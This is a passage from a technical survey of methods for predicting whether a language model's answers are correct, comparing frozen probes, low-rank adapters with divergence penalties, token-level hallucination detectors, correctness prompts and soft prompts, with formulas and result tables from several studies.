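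The strongest argument for probing a frozen model is that a probe cannot change the model's answers. The weights stay the same, so the model remains as accurate as before, and what developers have already established about its behaviour still holds. Azaria and Mitchell gave this as a reason for their approach in 2023, because fine-tuning a model for one purpose can make it worse at others. Freezing also keeps the graded examples valid, since the model would still give the answers that people or other models graded. If a probe turns out to be badly calibrated, its owner can replace it without changing the system that users rely on. Training that alters the weights can guarantee unchanged answers only if the original weights still produce them.

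Probing requires access to the model's activations, which companies don't provide when they offer a model only through a text interface. Also, a probe on frozen representations can use only what the model already computes. The model learned those representations mainly to produce text, so they may not hold evidence about correctness in a form that a small classifier can read.

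## Training low-rank adapters to predict correctness

Training the language model together with the classifier adjusts the model's representations, as well as the classifier's weights, to fit the correctness labels. Researchers first did this by updating the whole model. Low-rank adapters reduce the number of trained parameters to well under 1% of that.

### A confidence head trained with the whole model

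In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) trained Anthropic models of up to 52 billion parameters to predict P(IK), where IK stands for "I know". P(IK) is the probability that the model will answer a question q correctly, P(success | q), estimated before it proposes an answer rather than by judging a finished one.

Kadavath and colleagues sampled 30 answers to each question and graded them. If 20 were correct, the training set contained 20 copies of the question labelled 1 and 10 copies labelled 0, so the log loss was lowest at a forecast of 20/30, or 0.67. A new output called a value head turned the activation at the question's last token into a probability. They trained both the head and every weight in the model on this loss. They found that they needed unusually large batches, of 7,680 examples, because single labels are noisy under this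 scheme.

One 52-billion-parameter classifier was trained on trivia questions alone, and another on four tasks: trivia, arithmetic, writing Python functions, and predicting the last word of a passage (LAMBADA). Neither classifier's training data included GSM8K, a set of school maths problems.

| Test set | AUROC, trivia only | AUROC, four tasks | Brier score, trivia only | Brier score, four tasks |
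|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.864 | 0.873 | 0.151 | 0.145 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.987 | 0.194 | 0.042 |
| LAMBADA | 0.606 | 0.853 | 0.431 | 0.108 |
| Python functions | 0.687 | 0.881 | 0.164 | 0.109 |
| GSM8K | 0.624 | 0.752 | 0.200 | 0.121 |

The forecasts were well calibrated on new trivia questions, but their calibration transferred badly to other tasks. On arithmetic, the classifier trained only on trivia ranked questions very well, yet its Brier score was more than four times that of the classifier trained on all four tasks. On LAMBADA, the trivia-only classifier gave low forecasts to everything, and its Brier score was worse than the 0.25 that a constant forecast of 0.5 would get. More varied training improved the ranking on GSM8K too, but the forecasts went from mostly too low to too high.

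The classifier also responded to relevant articles placed before a question, although it had been trained on questions without them. For a question asking which US state's rodeo hall of fame was established in 2013, it predicted an 18% chance that the model would answer correctly. When a Wikipedia article on the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame preceded the question, the prediction rose to 78%.

Kadavath and colleagues trained the head and the model together, so these results don't show how much the changed features contributed. Their method also requires storing and running a second full-sized model.

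### How a low-rank adapter works

Much of a language model's computation consists of multiplying vectors by weight matrices. Ordinary fine-tuning changes a matrix W₀ by adding an update with just as many entries. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, proposed leaving W₀ frozen and building the update from two thin matrices:

$$W = W_0 + \frac{\alpha}{r}BA$$

The rank r is a small number that the researcher chooses, and α is a constant that scales the update. If W₀ is 4,096 by 4,096 and r is 8, then A has 8 rows and 4,096 columns, while B has 4,096 rows and 8 columns. A reduces the input to eight numbers, and B expands them into a correction to the output. This correction is always a weighted sum of B's eight columns.

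| Trainable part | Numbers to train |
|---|---|
| Linear probe on 4,096 features | 4,097 |
| Rank-8 adapter on one 4,096 × 4,096 matrix | 65,536 |
| The same matrix in full | 16,777,216 |
| Rank-8 adapters on two such matrices in each of 32 layers | 4,194,304 |

An adapter on a single matrix trains 0.4% as many parameters as the matrix contains. In a realistic setting for a model with 7 billion parameters, the adapters total about 0.06% of the model's size. That is still roughly a thousand times the size of a linear probe, so adapters can overfit a small set of graded examples much more easily.

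Before training, A contains random values and B contains only zeros, so their product is zero and the adapted model starts out identical to the original. Kapoor and colleagues used a rank of 8 and an α of 32, which multiplies BA by 4. *Evaluating Persistent Calibration under Evolving Model Knowledge* (2026) gives a more recent recipe for confidence training, with the same rank but an α of 16, which multiplies BA by 2. Hu and colleagues point out that, with the usual optimiser, changing α acts much like changing the learning rate, so this difference matters less than it may seem.

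Low-rank adaptation assumes that a new task needs only a simple change to each matrix. Hu and colleagues found that a rank of one or two could be enough to adapt GPT-3, whose matrices have a full rank of 12,288. But they adapted it to ordinary language tasks, and predicting correctness may need a different rank.

### One training step

Suppose a graded example consists of the question "What is the capital of Australia?", the answer "Sydney" and the label y = 0. The model processes the question and answer with its adapters active. A confidence head, which can be as simple as a linear probe, takes the final activation h and returns a probability p = 0.7 that the answer is correct. The log loss is −ln(1 − 0.7), or 1.20.

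The derivative of this loss with respect to the head's log-odds is p − y, which is 0.7 here. From it follow two gradients, one for the head's weights w and one for the activation:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w} = (p-y)\,h, \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial h} = (p-y)\,w$$

Fitting a probe uses only the gradient for w, because h cannot change. Training through the model also sends the gradient for h backwards through the layers. Let x be the input to an adapted matrix, and let g be the gradient that arrives at its output. The adapter's gradients are

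$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial B} = \frac{\alpha}{r}\, g\,(Ax)^\top, \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial A} = \frac{\alpha}{r}\, B^\top g\, x^\top$$

The optimiser moves A and B a small distance against these gradients and leaves W₀ unchanged. B is zero on the first step, so the gradient for A is also zero and only B changes. Both change on later steps. When the model next processes the same text, its activations will differ from the first adapted layer onwards, at every token of the question and the answer. The final activation can then contain information about correctness that it previously lacked or held in a form the head couldn't use.

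Training the adapters takes far more compute than fitting a probe. Stored activations go out of date as soon as the adapters change, so each step has to run the model forwards and backwards again. Kapoor and colleagues trained for 10,000 steps of 32 examples, which is about 16 passes through their 20,000 questions. Each run took one to three GPU-days on four GPUs with 48 GB of memory.

Training an adapter nevertheless needs much less memory than training the whole model, mainly because the optimiser stores extra numbers for every weight it updates, and adapter training updates far fewer weights. For GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, Hu and colleagues reduced the memory needed for training from 1.2 TB to 350 GB. The saved adapter took up 35 MB.

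### Why the model must stay near its original behaviour

The correctness loss measures nothing except the confidence estimate. It would permit any change to the features that lowered the loss on the graded examples, even one that ruined the model's ability to write or to recall facts. Researchers therefore add a penalty for departing from the original model's predictions. In Kapoor and colleagues' version, the total loss is

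$$L(\theta) = L_{\text{correct}}(\theta) + \kappa\, R(\theta; \theta_0)$$

where θ₀ stands for the original model, θ for the adapted one, R for the divergence between their next-token probabilities, and κ for the weight of the penalty.

Averaged over six models, adding the penalty reduced ECE from 29.9% to 10.8% but raised AUROC only from 70.2% to 71.6%. Nearly all of the improvement in the confidence estimates was therefore in calibration. The penalty didn't affect the answers in this experiment, because the original model wrote them before the adapters were used.

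The most likely reason is overfitting. After many passes through the same examples, an adapter with several million trainable parameters can fit the training labels almost perfectly, which pushes its estimates towards 0 and 1. If this carries over to new questions, the estimates become much too extreme but stay in roughly the same order. The penalty discourages this because changes large enough to memorise labels usually also disturb the next-token probabilities.

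Kapoor and colleagues label the penalty "KL" in their results table, but define it in their appendix as the Jensen-Shannon divergence, a related measure. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between two distributions p and q over the next token v is

$$\text{KL}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_v p(v) \ln \frac{p(v)}{q(v)}$$

The penalty is zero when the two distributions are identical, and its value depends on their order. With the original model as p and the adapted model as q, the penalty is large when the adapted model gives almost no probability to a token that is likely under the original. In the reverse order, it is large when the adapted model gives high probability to a token that is very unlikely under the original. The penalty can then stay fairly low even if the adapted model concentrates on just one of several continuations that are likely under the original.

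The Jensen-Shannon divergence compares each distribution with their average, m:

$$\text{JSD}(p, q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{KL}(p \,\|\, m) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{KL}(q \,\|\, m), \qquad m = \tfrac{1}{2}(p+q)$$

The Jensen-Shannon divergence between two distributions is the same in either order and never exceeds ln 2, or about 0.69. Suppose the original model gives "Canberra" a probability of 0.9 and "Sydney" 0.1, and the adapted model gives them 0.6 and 0.4. The KL divergence is 0.23 with the original model first and 0.31 with the adapted model first, while the Jensen-Shannon divergence is 0.06. Kapoor and colleagues found that neither order of KL gave the best performance and chose Jensen-Shannon for practical reasons. They applied it only to the answer tokens.

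A different safeguard is to continue training on ordinary text. *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (2021) describes models that learn to label finished solutions as correct or incorrect. They train on an equal mix of graded solutions and language data, and the two losses are simply added. This trains the model to predict text well, but doesn't require its predictions to match the original model's.

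### Scoring each token of a long answer

A single probability is of limited use for a long answer that mixes true and false details. In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) trained detectors that estimate the probability that each token belongs to a fabricated name, date, citation or similar detail.

The labels came from Claude Sonnet 4, which searched the web to check each detail. Details it could not verify counted as fabricated. A person who checked 50 labels agreed with 84% of them. In a test with errors planted in text based on Wikipedia, the process caught 81% of the errors and wrongly flagged 16% of the accurate details. Labelling cost about $0.70 per long answer, or about $15,000 for the roughly 22,000 answers in the training set. Training the adapters for an 8-billion-parameter model took less than two hours on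 one GPU, so labels accounted for most of the cost.

The detector's head is linear and reads a layer 95% of the way through the network, which is layer 30 of 32 in Llama 3.1 8B. The adapters sit in all the layers before it. For token i, the head outputs a probability pᵢ, and the loss combines two terms:

$$L_{\text{probe}} = (1-\omega)\sum_{i} w_i\,\text{BCE}(y_i, p_i) \;+\; \omega \sum_{s} \text{BCE}\bigl(y_s, \max_{i \in s} p_i\bigr)$$

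BCE (binary cross-entropy) is the log loss for a single label. The first term scores every token separately. Tokens inside a labelled detail have weight wᵢ = 10 and all others have weight 1, because ordinary words would otherwise dominate the loss. The second term scores each labelled span s by its highest token probability.

The second term is useful because often only part of a span is wrong. In "born in 2002", the error may be only in the last two digits. Suppose three tokens in a fabricated span have probabilities of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.9. Scoring each token separately gives a total loss of 4.71 before weighting, mostly from two tokens that contain no error. Scoring the span by its maximum probability gives a loss of 0.11. In an accurate span, by contrast, a single high probability is enough to make the maximum term large.

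During training, ω rises from 0 to 1. The token-wise term gives the detector a signal at every position early on, and the maximum term later lets it focus on the tokens that reveal the error.

### What the penalty costs and protects

Obeso and colleagues combined this loss with a penalty of weight λ:

$$L_{\text{total}} = (1-\lambda)\,L_{\text{probe}} + \lambda\, L_{\text{penalty}}$$

They tried both an ordinary language-modelling loss and the KL divergence from the original model. A frozen probe needs neither. *Neural Probe-Based Hallucination Detection for Large Language Models* (Liang and Wang, 2025) applies the token-level approach with a neural network and includes a KL term for probes that have adapters.

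To see how much the adapters changed Llama 3.1 8B, Obeso and colleagues measured the average KL divergence per token on 750 chat prompts. They also had GPT-4.1 compare the adapted model's answers with the original's; a win rate of 50% means equal quality. Finally, they tested both models on MMLU.

| Training | KL divergence | Win rate (%) | MMLU accuracy (%) | Detection AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
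| Linear probe, model unchanged | 0 | 50.0 | 70.9 | 0.8535 |
| Adapters, no penalty | 0.1048 | 35.9 | 63.4 | 0.8938 |
| Language-modelling penalty, λ = 0.01 | 0.0502 | 34.4 | 67.4 | 0.8938 |
| Language-modelling penalty, λ = 0.5 | 0.0610 | 47.2 | 72.1 | 0.8880 |
| KL penalty, λ = 0.01 | 0.0506 | 32.5 | 67.6 | 0.8939 |
| KL penalty, λ = 0.5 | 0.0046 | 52.8 | 71.2 | 0.8898 |

*AUC is the same measure as AUROC, computed here over individual details in long answers.*

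Without a penalty, the adapters lowered MMLU accuracy by 7.5 percentage points, and GPT-4.1 preferred the original model's answers by a wide margin. A KL penalty with a weight of 0.5 removed the measurable damage and lowered detection AUC by only 0.004. At least on this model, a detector can therefore keep most of the benefit of adapted features without a measurable loss of general ability.

A weak KL penalty (λ = 0.01) halved the KL divergence compared with no penalty but didn't improve the win rate. The language-modelling penalty was a poor substitute for the KL penalty. Raising its weight from 0.01 to 0.5 slightly increased the divergence, probably because the model began to overfit the training text.

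The win rate of 52.8% isn't good evidence of an improvement. Obeso and colleagues also tested a KL weight of 0.9999, which should leave the model almost unchanged, and the win rate was 46.3%. Both results fall outside the estimated margin of error around 50%, the win rate expected for two equally good models, so the error estimates probably leave out some of the variation between training runs.

Even a small divergence per token adds up over a long answer. At 0.0046 per token, it reaches about 2.3 over 500 tokens, so a typical answer from the adapted model would be roughly ten times as probable under that model as under the original. The two models may be equally good and still write different answers, which matters if people have approved or graded the original model's answers.

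Some of the changes were arguably improvements. Obeso and colleagues noticed that models adapted with a weak language-modelling penalty and the head on the last layer sometimes became more cautious. In one case, Llama 3.3 70B still named the wrong referee but added that it could not confirm the name. In another, it wrote that it could not solve an anagram for which the original model had confidently given an impossible answer. The smaller Llama model listed studies on collagen and arthritis, then stated that it could not find them.

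These are a few selected examples, and the effect appeared only with the head on the last layer. The model computes its next-token probabilities from that layer, so a change there that helps detection may directly alter what the model writes.

### Running the adapters while the model answers

The adapters can stay active while the model writes its answer, so one run produces both the text and the confidence estimate with almost no extra computation. Adding BA to the original weights once lets the model run at its original speed. Keeping a rank-8 adapter separate instead adds about 0.4% to the arithmetic for each adapted matrix.

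The estimate is also available before the answer is complete. Obeso and colleagues used it to interrupt Llama 3.3 70B and have it abstain whenever a token's score passed 0.5. On SimpleQA, a set of hard factual questions, accuracy on attempted questions rose from 27.9% to 50.4%, but the share of questions attempted fell from 76.1% to 19.1%. The system therefore answered about 10% of all questions correctly, down from 21%. A probe on a frozen model can also score each token and stop the answer early, so this advantage isn't specific to adapters.

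A drawback of training adapters is that it also changes the model's behaviour, and the change can be very large. In *RAGognizer*, Ridder, Lessel and Schilling (2026) deliberately accepted this change and trained adapters on the sum of a language-modelling loss and a token-level detection loss. The training questions came with retrieved documents, and about half had no answer in them. The hallucination rate of Llama 2 7B, measured by whether the documents supported its answers, fell from 57.0% to 13.3%. Fine-tuning on reference answers alone did not produce the same reduction, which suggests that the detection loss contributed to it.

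That model is better for most purposes, but it did not produce the graded examples. Suppose an estimator was calibrated on answers of which 57% contained an error, and the error rate then falls to 13%. If the distributions of its scores for right and for wrong answers stay the same, an estimated error probability of 0.5 now corresponds to a true rate of about 0.10. The owner would have to collect and grade new answers to recalibrate the estimator.

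Ridder and colleagues also measured how much keeping the model able to generate text reduces the detector's performance. With Qwen3-4B, the detector's AUROC was 92.7% in the normal design and 93.1% when they dropped language modelling altogether. Moving the head to the last layer as well raised it to 93.7%.

### Running the adapters in a second pass

Alternatively, the original model can write the answer first, then run over the question and finished answer again with the adapters switched on. Kapoor and colleagues use their adapters this way. Like a frozen probe, this second pass leaves the answers unchanged. The model's general abilities matter in the second pass only as far as they help it judge the answer.

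Switching is easy in principle. A rank-8 adapter with 4.2 million numbers takes up about 8 MB, and serving systems such as *S-LoRA* (2023) can run thousands of adapters on one base model. Most of the extra computation comes from processing the text again. As a model writes, it stores vectors called keys and values for every token in every layer, in what is known as the KV cache, so that it doesn't have to recompute them for each new token. An ordinary adapter would have produced different keys and values, so the second pass can't use this cache.

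*Activated LoRA* (Greenewald, Lastras and colleagues, 2025) avoids the problem by applying the adapter only from a chosen point onwards, such as the start of an instruction placed after the answer. Everything before that point keeps its original keys and values. With T cached tokens and n new ones, the computation before the adapter's first output grows in proportion to T × n, compared with (T + n)² for an ordinary adapter. In the paper's timing tests, evaluating a finished answer was up to 35 times as fast. *Efficient Multi-Adapter LLM Serving via Cross-Model KV-Cache Reuse with Activated LoRA* (2025) describes a version for vLLM, a widely used serving program, in which the base model can also reuse what the adapter has already processed.

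The table compares the options for a model with 14 billion parameters, a question and answer totalling 1,000 tokens, and a 20-token instruction for the second pass. The percentages are relative to the arithmetic in the original run and exclude attention, whose arithmetic grows faster with length.

| Method | Extra arithmetic per answer | Effect on the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe on the frozen model | About 10,000 operations | None |
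| Rank-8 adapters active throughout | Under 0.5%, or almost none if merged | Can be large; depends on the penalty |
| Ordinary adapters, second pass | About 102%, or 29 trillion operations | None |
| Activated LoRA, second pass | About 2%, or 0.6 trillion operations | None |

The added delay is less than 102%, because a model can read a finished text in parallel but has to write one token at a time. An ordinary second pass also takes much less compute than sampling ten more answers. It still takes far more than a linear probe, and the difference would matter for a service that answers millions of questions.

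Activated LoRA nearly solves the problem of extra computation, but it keeps the representations of the question and answer frozen and adapts only those of the tokens that follow. An ordinary adapter can also change the earlier representations so that the information it needs is easier to find later. Greenewald and colleagues suggest that this is why Activated LoRA sometimes needs a higher rank. It matched the accuracy of ordinary adapters on their tasks, and they mention estimating a model's certainty as a possible use.

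Either kind of second pass relies on an adapter trained for one set of original weights, which developers may later update. *Evaluating Persistent Calibration under Evolving Model Knowledge* reports some success in moving a confidence adapter to later versions of a model without retraining it. The adapted model assigns probabilities to the digits 0 to 9, and the confidence estimate is the probability-weighted average of those digits, rescaled to between 0 and 1. Early experiments indicated that it was crucial for this transfer to use each version's own output layer rather than train a separate confidence head and move it with the adapter.

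## Adding a written or learned prompt

Researchers can estimate a model's confidence without adding a new classifier. The model's output layer already turns activations into word probabilities, so they can ask the model whether an answer is correct and use the probability of "yes" as the estimate. They can write the question themselves or train a set of vectors to take its place.

### The correctness prompt

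A correctness prompt, such as "Is the proposed answer correct? A) no B) yes", follows the finished answer. As with the true-or-false question described earlier, the estimate compares the probabilities of two replies. In terms of their logits ℓ_A and ℓ_B, it is

$$P(\text{correct}) \approx \sigma(\ell_B - \ell_A)$$

Suppose the model gives "B" a probability of 0.06 and "A" 0.02. The estimate is 0.75, although 92% of the probability went to other replies. Some of those replies may be the same option in another form, such as "b" or "(B)". *Grounded or Guessing?* (2026) estimates confidence for models that take images as well as text. To account for these variants, it collects the logits of all of them and keeps the highest for each option.

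Each logit is the dot product of the final activation h with a vector u that the output layer holds for that token, so

$$\ell_B - \ell_A = (u_B - u_A) \cdot h$$

The correctness prompt is therefore a linear probe on the last layer at the prompt's last token. Its weights come from pretraining instead of graded examples, so it needs no further training, but nobody has fitted its direction to actual correctness.

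Researchers often call this method P(True), after Kadavath and colleagues, but their prompts differ. *Calibrating LLM Confidence by Probing Perturbed Representation Stability* (2025) lists "no" as the first option, while Kapoor and colleagues list "yes" first. In *Adaptation with Self-Evaluation to Improve Selective Prediction in LLMs* (2023), Chen, Yoon and colleagues sample four more answers and show them to the model before asking. Untrained prompts are sensitive to small changes, so two papers' P(True) results may not be comparable.

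### Training adapters on the prompt

Kapoor and colleagues compared three ways of learning from graded examples, and only one of them uses a correctness prompt.

| Version | Text after the answer | What training changes | Source of the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe | None | A small neural network | The network's output |
| LoRA | None | The network and the adapters | The network's output |
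| LoRA + Prompt | A correctness question | The adapters | The probabilities of "i" and "ii" |

In the third version, "i" stands for no and "ii" for yes. Kapoor and colleagues fine-tuned the adapters on text that ends with the right numeral. This version has no new classifier, so the adapters have to change the final activation so that the model's existing output layer favours the right numeral.

The two LoRA versions differ in two ways. The prompted version has extra text after the answer, which gives the model more positions at which to process the question and answer once the task is clear. It also starts from a pretrained output layer, while the other version starts from an untrained network. Kapoor and colleagues describe the comparison as a test of how much a language framing helps, and they conclude that the prompt is key to good performance, but the comparison doesn't separate the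 effects of these two differences. Placing a new classifier after the same prompt would separate them.

### The argument from pretraining

The usual argument for a prompt is that it turns the task into next-word prediction, which the model has already been trained to do. *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning* (Malladi, Wettig and colleagues, 2022) makes this argument precise. It starts with the derivative of the loss with respect to the model's output before fine-tuning. For a yes-or-no question, this derivative is p − y, the model's estimate minus the label.

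The answer "Sydney" to the question about Australia's capital has a label of 0. An untrained classifier gives it an estimate of about 0.5 regardless of what the pretrained model has learned, so the derivative is about 0.5. If a correctness prompt already gives an estimate of 0.1, the derivative is 0.1 and little is left to learn. Malladi and colleagues call a task natural if this derivative shrinks to zero as the pretrained model becomes wider. A task with a randomly initialised classifier cannot be natural in this sense, because the classifier's first outputs are arbitrary however good the model is.

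They proved that fine-tuning on a natural task changes a very wide model only mildly, under some technical conditions on the network. The output f for an input x then changes almost linearly with the weights θ:

$$f(x;\theta_t) - f(x;\theta_{t-1}) \approx \nabla f(x;\theta_0) \cdot (\theta_t - \theta_{t-1})$$

The gradient ∇f stays close to its value at the original model's parameters, θ₀, so training amounts to finding a weighted sum of fixed features, one for each parameter. This resembles fitting a linear probe, but with far more features than a single activation provides. Malladi and colleagues also showed that low-rank adapters with high enough rank keep this behaviour.

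They tested the theory on RoBERTa-base, a small model that fills in missing words, using 14 text classification tasks with 16 or 64 labelled examples per class. The linear description was nearly as accurate as ordinary fine-tuning on 12 tasks, and eight tasks met all their criteria for mild change. On some tasks the accuracy gap was 3 percentage points with a prompt and up to 16 without one. A poor prompt also widened the gap. The prompt for sorting questions by type was just a colon, and with 16 examples per class the linear description reached 56.0% accuracy, compared with 80.3% for fine-tuning.

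These results show that a good prompt makes fine-tuning simpler to describe, but not necessarily more accurate. They also don't always fit the theory. Before any fine-tuning, RoBERTa did much better than chance on two tasks about whether one sentence follows from another, yet the linear description failed on both. On two related tasks, RoBERTa started near chance and the description worked.

Correctness may not be a natural task for the models that Kapoor and colleagues used. If it were, the error of an untrained correctness prompt should shrink as models grow, but calibration did not improve with stronger models. This is only a rough test because the models differ in more than width, but it suggests that the adapters had to make much more than a small correction.

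### Task formats in safety classification

In *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation*, Alderete, Betageri and colleagues (2026) compare the two formats more carefully, though on a different task. They trained a language model with 400 million parameters to label users' prompts as safe or unsafe, using about 29,000 examples and three formats: a new classifier, a generated verdict word, and a verdict followed by a one-sentence reason. They trained the first two with 15 random seeds each and the third with nine.

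| LoRA training format | Familiar test set (%) | Adversarial prompts (%) | Real user prompts (%) | Harmless prompts flagged (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New classifier | 78.0 | 54.5 | 75.4 | 61.7 |
| Verdict word | 78.7 | 55.7 | 76.8 | 66.0 |
| Verdict and reason | 82.7 | 69.0 | 84.5 | 29.1 |

*The first three columns give balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on safe and unsafe prompts; 50% is chance. The last column covers harmless prompts that look harmful, and lower is better.*

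On the familiar test set, the verdict word was 0.67 points ahead of the new classifier, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.78 to 2.12. Using the model's own output layer therefore made little or no difference. Alderete and colleagues had expected it to hurt, because the adapters would have to steer a frozen output layer with about 50,000 tokens.

Training the model to write a reason after its verdict added 4.0 points, while training it on a sentence of the same length with no relevant content added nothing. Because the reason comes after the verdict, it can't influence the verdict at test time and must help through what the adapters learn. Adapters for estimating confidence could similarly be trained to judge an answer and then explain why it is wrong.

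The similarity between the first two formats doesn't refute Kapoor and colleagues. Before training, the small model scored 48.0% when choosing between "safe" and "unsafe", which is no better than guessing. Malladi and colleagues' argument therefore gives no reason to expect an advantage from the verdict format. A larger model that can already judge answers to some extent might benefit more.

Alderete and colleagues review earlier results that conflict. Schick and Schütze (2021) found that prompts beat a new classifier when labelled examples were scarce, and that the lead shrank with more data. Li and colleagues (2023) adapted LLaMA 2 7B with LoRA and found that a new classifier scored 5 to 43 points higher than instruction tuning.

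Training settings can easily distort such comparisons. A related model that Alderete and colleagues tuned separately did 3.4 points worse with the standard LoRA learning rate than with the best one, a much larger gap than the one between a classifier and a verdict word. Kapoor and colleagues used one learning rate in all their experiments, although an untrained classifier and a pretrained output layer may need different ones.

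### Soft prompts

A soft prompt replaces the words of a written prompt with trainable vectors, which go directly into the model's first layer. Training backpropagates the loss through all the frozen layers and updates only these vectors. The trained vectors usually don't correspond to actual text, so people can't read them as an instruction.

A soft prompt leaves the model's weights unchanged but changes its activations at every later position. A soft prompt placed before the question can therefore change how the model processes the question and what it answers, while one placed after the answer affects only the computation that follows, much as Activated LoRA does.

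Chen and colleagues used both placements in a method called ASPIRE. They first trained a soft prompt θₚ, placed before the question, to make the reference answers more probable. This prompt raised the accuracy of OPT-2.7B, an open-weight model from Meta, from 60.7% to 80.5% on CoQA, a set of questions about passages of text, and from 21.4% to 29.2% on TriviaQA.

They then froze θₚ and had the model produce ten answers to each training question. An answer counted as correct if its words overlapped almost completely with the reference. The training set for self-evaluation kept the reference, up to two other correct answers and up to ten wrong ones, choosing those the model found most probable. A second soft prompt, θₛ, follows the answer and learns to make the model reply "correct" or "wrong":

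$$L(\theta_s) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{a\,\text{correct}} \ln P(\text{"correct"} \mid \theta_p, q, a, \theta_s) \;-\; \mathbb{E}_{a\,\text{wrong}} \ln P(\text{"wrong"} \mid \theta_p, q, a, \theta_s)$$

Here q is the question, a is the answer, and each 𝔼 is an average over one group of answers. Because the soft prompt θₛ comes last, the model can reuse the keys and values it stored while answering, so the second pass processes only the soft prompt. For a question and answer totaling 1,000 tokens, a prompt of 50 vectors adds about 5% to the arithmetic, excluding attention.

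Each soft prompt contains 50 vectors of 2,560 numbers, or 128,000 trainable numbers. That is 50 times as many as a linear probe on the same model would have. Rank-8 adapters on two square matrices in each of the model's 32 layers would have about 2.6 million, or 20 times as many as the soft prompt.

The loss gives correct and wrong answers equal weight, however often the model is right, so the learned score can't be read directly as the probability that an answer is correct. If the training answers otherwise resembled new ones, a score of 0.5 would mean about an 80% chance of being correct on CoQA and about 29% on TriviaQA. The score would need rescaling for each kind of question. Chen and colleagues measured only how well the score ranks answers.

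### Combining the learned score with likelihood

ASPIRE's final score g adds the learned self-evaluation to the likelihood of the answer:

$$g = (1-\alpha)\,\ln P(a \mid \theta_p, q)^{1/|a|} + \alpha\,\ln P_{\text{self}}$$

The exponent corrects for the number of tokens |a|, and P_self is the normalised probability of "correct". Chen and colleagues set α to 0.25, based on validation questions from TriviaQA. With this setting, an answer with a length-corrected likelihood of 0.6 and a P_self of 0.9 scores −0.41, while one with a likelihood of 0.8 and a P_self of 0.2 scores −0.57, so the first ranks higher despite its lower likelihood.

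| Score | CoQA | TriviaQA | SQuAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written prompt, "The answer is" | 50.76 | 56.03 | 56.99 |
| Semantic entropy, ten samples | 74.61 | 81.55 | 76.53 |
| Likelihood alone (α = 0) | 74.23 | 81.74 | 75.72 |
| Learned self-evaluation alone (α = 1) | 76.08 | 76.39 | 79.48 |
| Combined (α = 0.25) | 80.25 | 84.44 | 82.60 |

*AUROC in percent for OPT-2.7B with the first soft prompt in place. SQuAD is another set of questions about passages.*

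The written prompt ranked answers little better than chance, so learning the prompt made a large difference. Using a larger model didn't help the untrained prompts, which also scored between 46% and 57% on OPT-30B, a model with about eleven times as many parameters.

The learned score was slightly better than likelihood on CoQA but more than 5 points worse on TriviaQA. Chen and colleagues tested six OPT and GPT-2 models on the three datasets, and self-evaluation alone beat likelihood in only four of the 18 combinations. On CoQA, it did so only with OPT-2.7B.

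The combined score beat both of its parts in all 18 combinations, beating likelihood by 2 to 8 points. The second soft prompt therefore adds information that the likelihood lacks, even where it performs worse on its own. Most of ASPIRE's performance still comes from the likelihood, which requires no graded examples and should be available to any rival method too.

ASPIRE also needs a fair amount of data. The results above used 50,000 training questions per dataset. On CoQA, AUROC was 67.0% with 1,000 questions, 73.7% with 2,000 and 78.3% with 10,000. The 1,000-question result was below the 71.0% that semantic entropy reached on the original model without training. Part of that shortfall may come from the first soft prompt, which was trained on the same reduced set.

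The choice of wrong answers also matters. When Chen and colleagues sampled them at a very high temperature, which gives improbable answers, AUROC on CoQA fell to 77.9%. A very low temperature, which mostly gives the same answer repeatedly, had about the same result. Self-evaluation seems to benefit most from varied mistakes that the model is likely to make.

### Soft prompts and frozen probes

Chen and colleagues compared ASPIRE with likelihood, sampling and written prompts, but not with a probe or adapters. Their results do not show whether a linear probe combined with likelihood would have done as well with much less computation.

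There is a theoretical reason to expect soft prompts to help. *Why Do Pretrained Language Models Help in Downstream Tasks?* (Wei, Xie and Ma, 2021) analyses a model of text in which each token depends on a hidden state. It compares a linear classifier on a frozen model's predicted token probabilities with the same classifier plus a soft prompt.

In a small example, state 1 always produces token x, state 2 always produces y, and state 3 produces either with equal probability. After one text, the states have probabilities 0.25, 0 and 0.75. After another, they have probabilities 0.625, 0.375 and 0. The model gives x a probability of 0.625 both times, so a classifier that uses only this prediction can't distinguish the texts. If the label depends on whether state 1 is more than three times as likely as state 2, the classifier must get one text wrong. A soft prompt that rules out state 3 changes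 the predictions to 1 and 0.625, and the classifier can then separate the texts.

Wei and colleagues proved that the classifier alone can recover the label if no hidden state's effect on the predictions is a weighted sum of the other states' effects. With a soft prompt, this has to hold only for the states that matter to the label, provided that how the states follow one another meets a further condition. They also trained small models on artificial text with ten different tokens. Soft prompts improved accuracy at every number of hidden states tested, from 4 to 30, and helped most when there were more states than tokens.

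The theory probably exaggerates the disadvantage of a real probe. The theory's classifier uses only the predicted probabilities, while a real probe uses thousands of numbers from a middle layer, in which the states may remain distinct. The theory's soft prompt also comes before the text, whereas ASPIRE's second prompt comes after the answer and so can't remove irrelevant information from the activations at earlier positions.

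*Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)* (2026) includes a linear probe on a frozen model, the baseline that ASPIRE lacks. The task is to detect false answers, either before the model writes them or after it has processed them.

A probe can also use a written prompt. *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* asks the model for its confidence before and after it solves a problem, then fits linear probes to the activation at the last token of each request. Comparing such a probe with a soft prompt in the same position would show how much is gained by learning the prompt instead of writing it.

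## How large the measured gap is

On questions like those in the training data, adapted features have given a higher AUROC than frozen ones in every direct comparison so far, though not always by a reliable margin. The gain is most often between 0.03 and 0.06, but it ranges from almost nothing to 0.16. Kapoor and colleagues argued in 2024 that frozen features are not enough for open-ended questions, and three later studies measured the difference on other models and tasks. None of the four studies made the frozen probe as strong as it could have been, so the true gap may be smaller.

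### Exam questions with and without options

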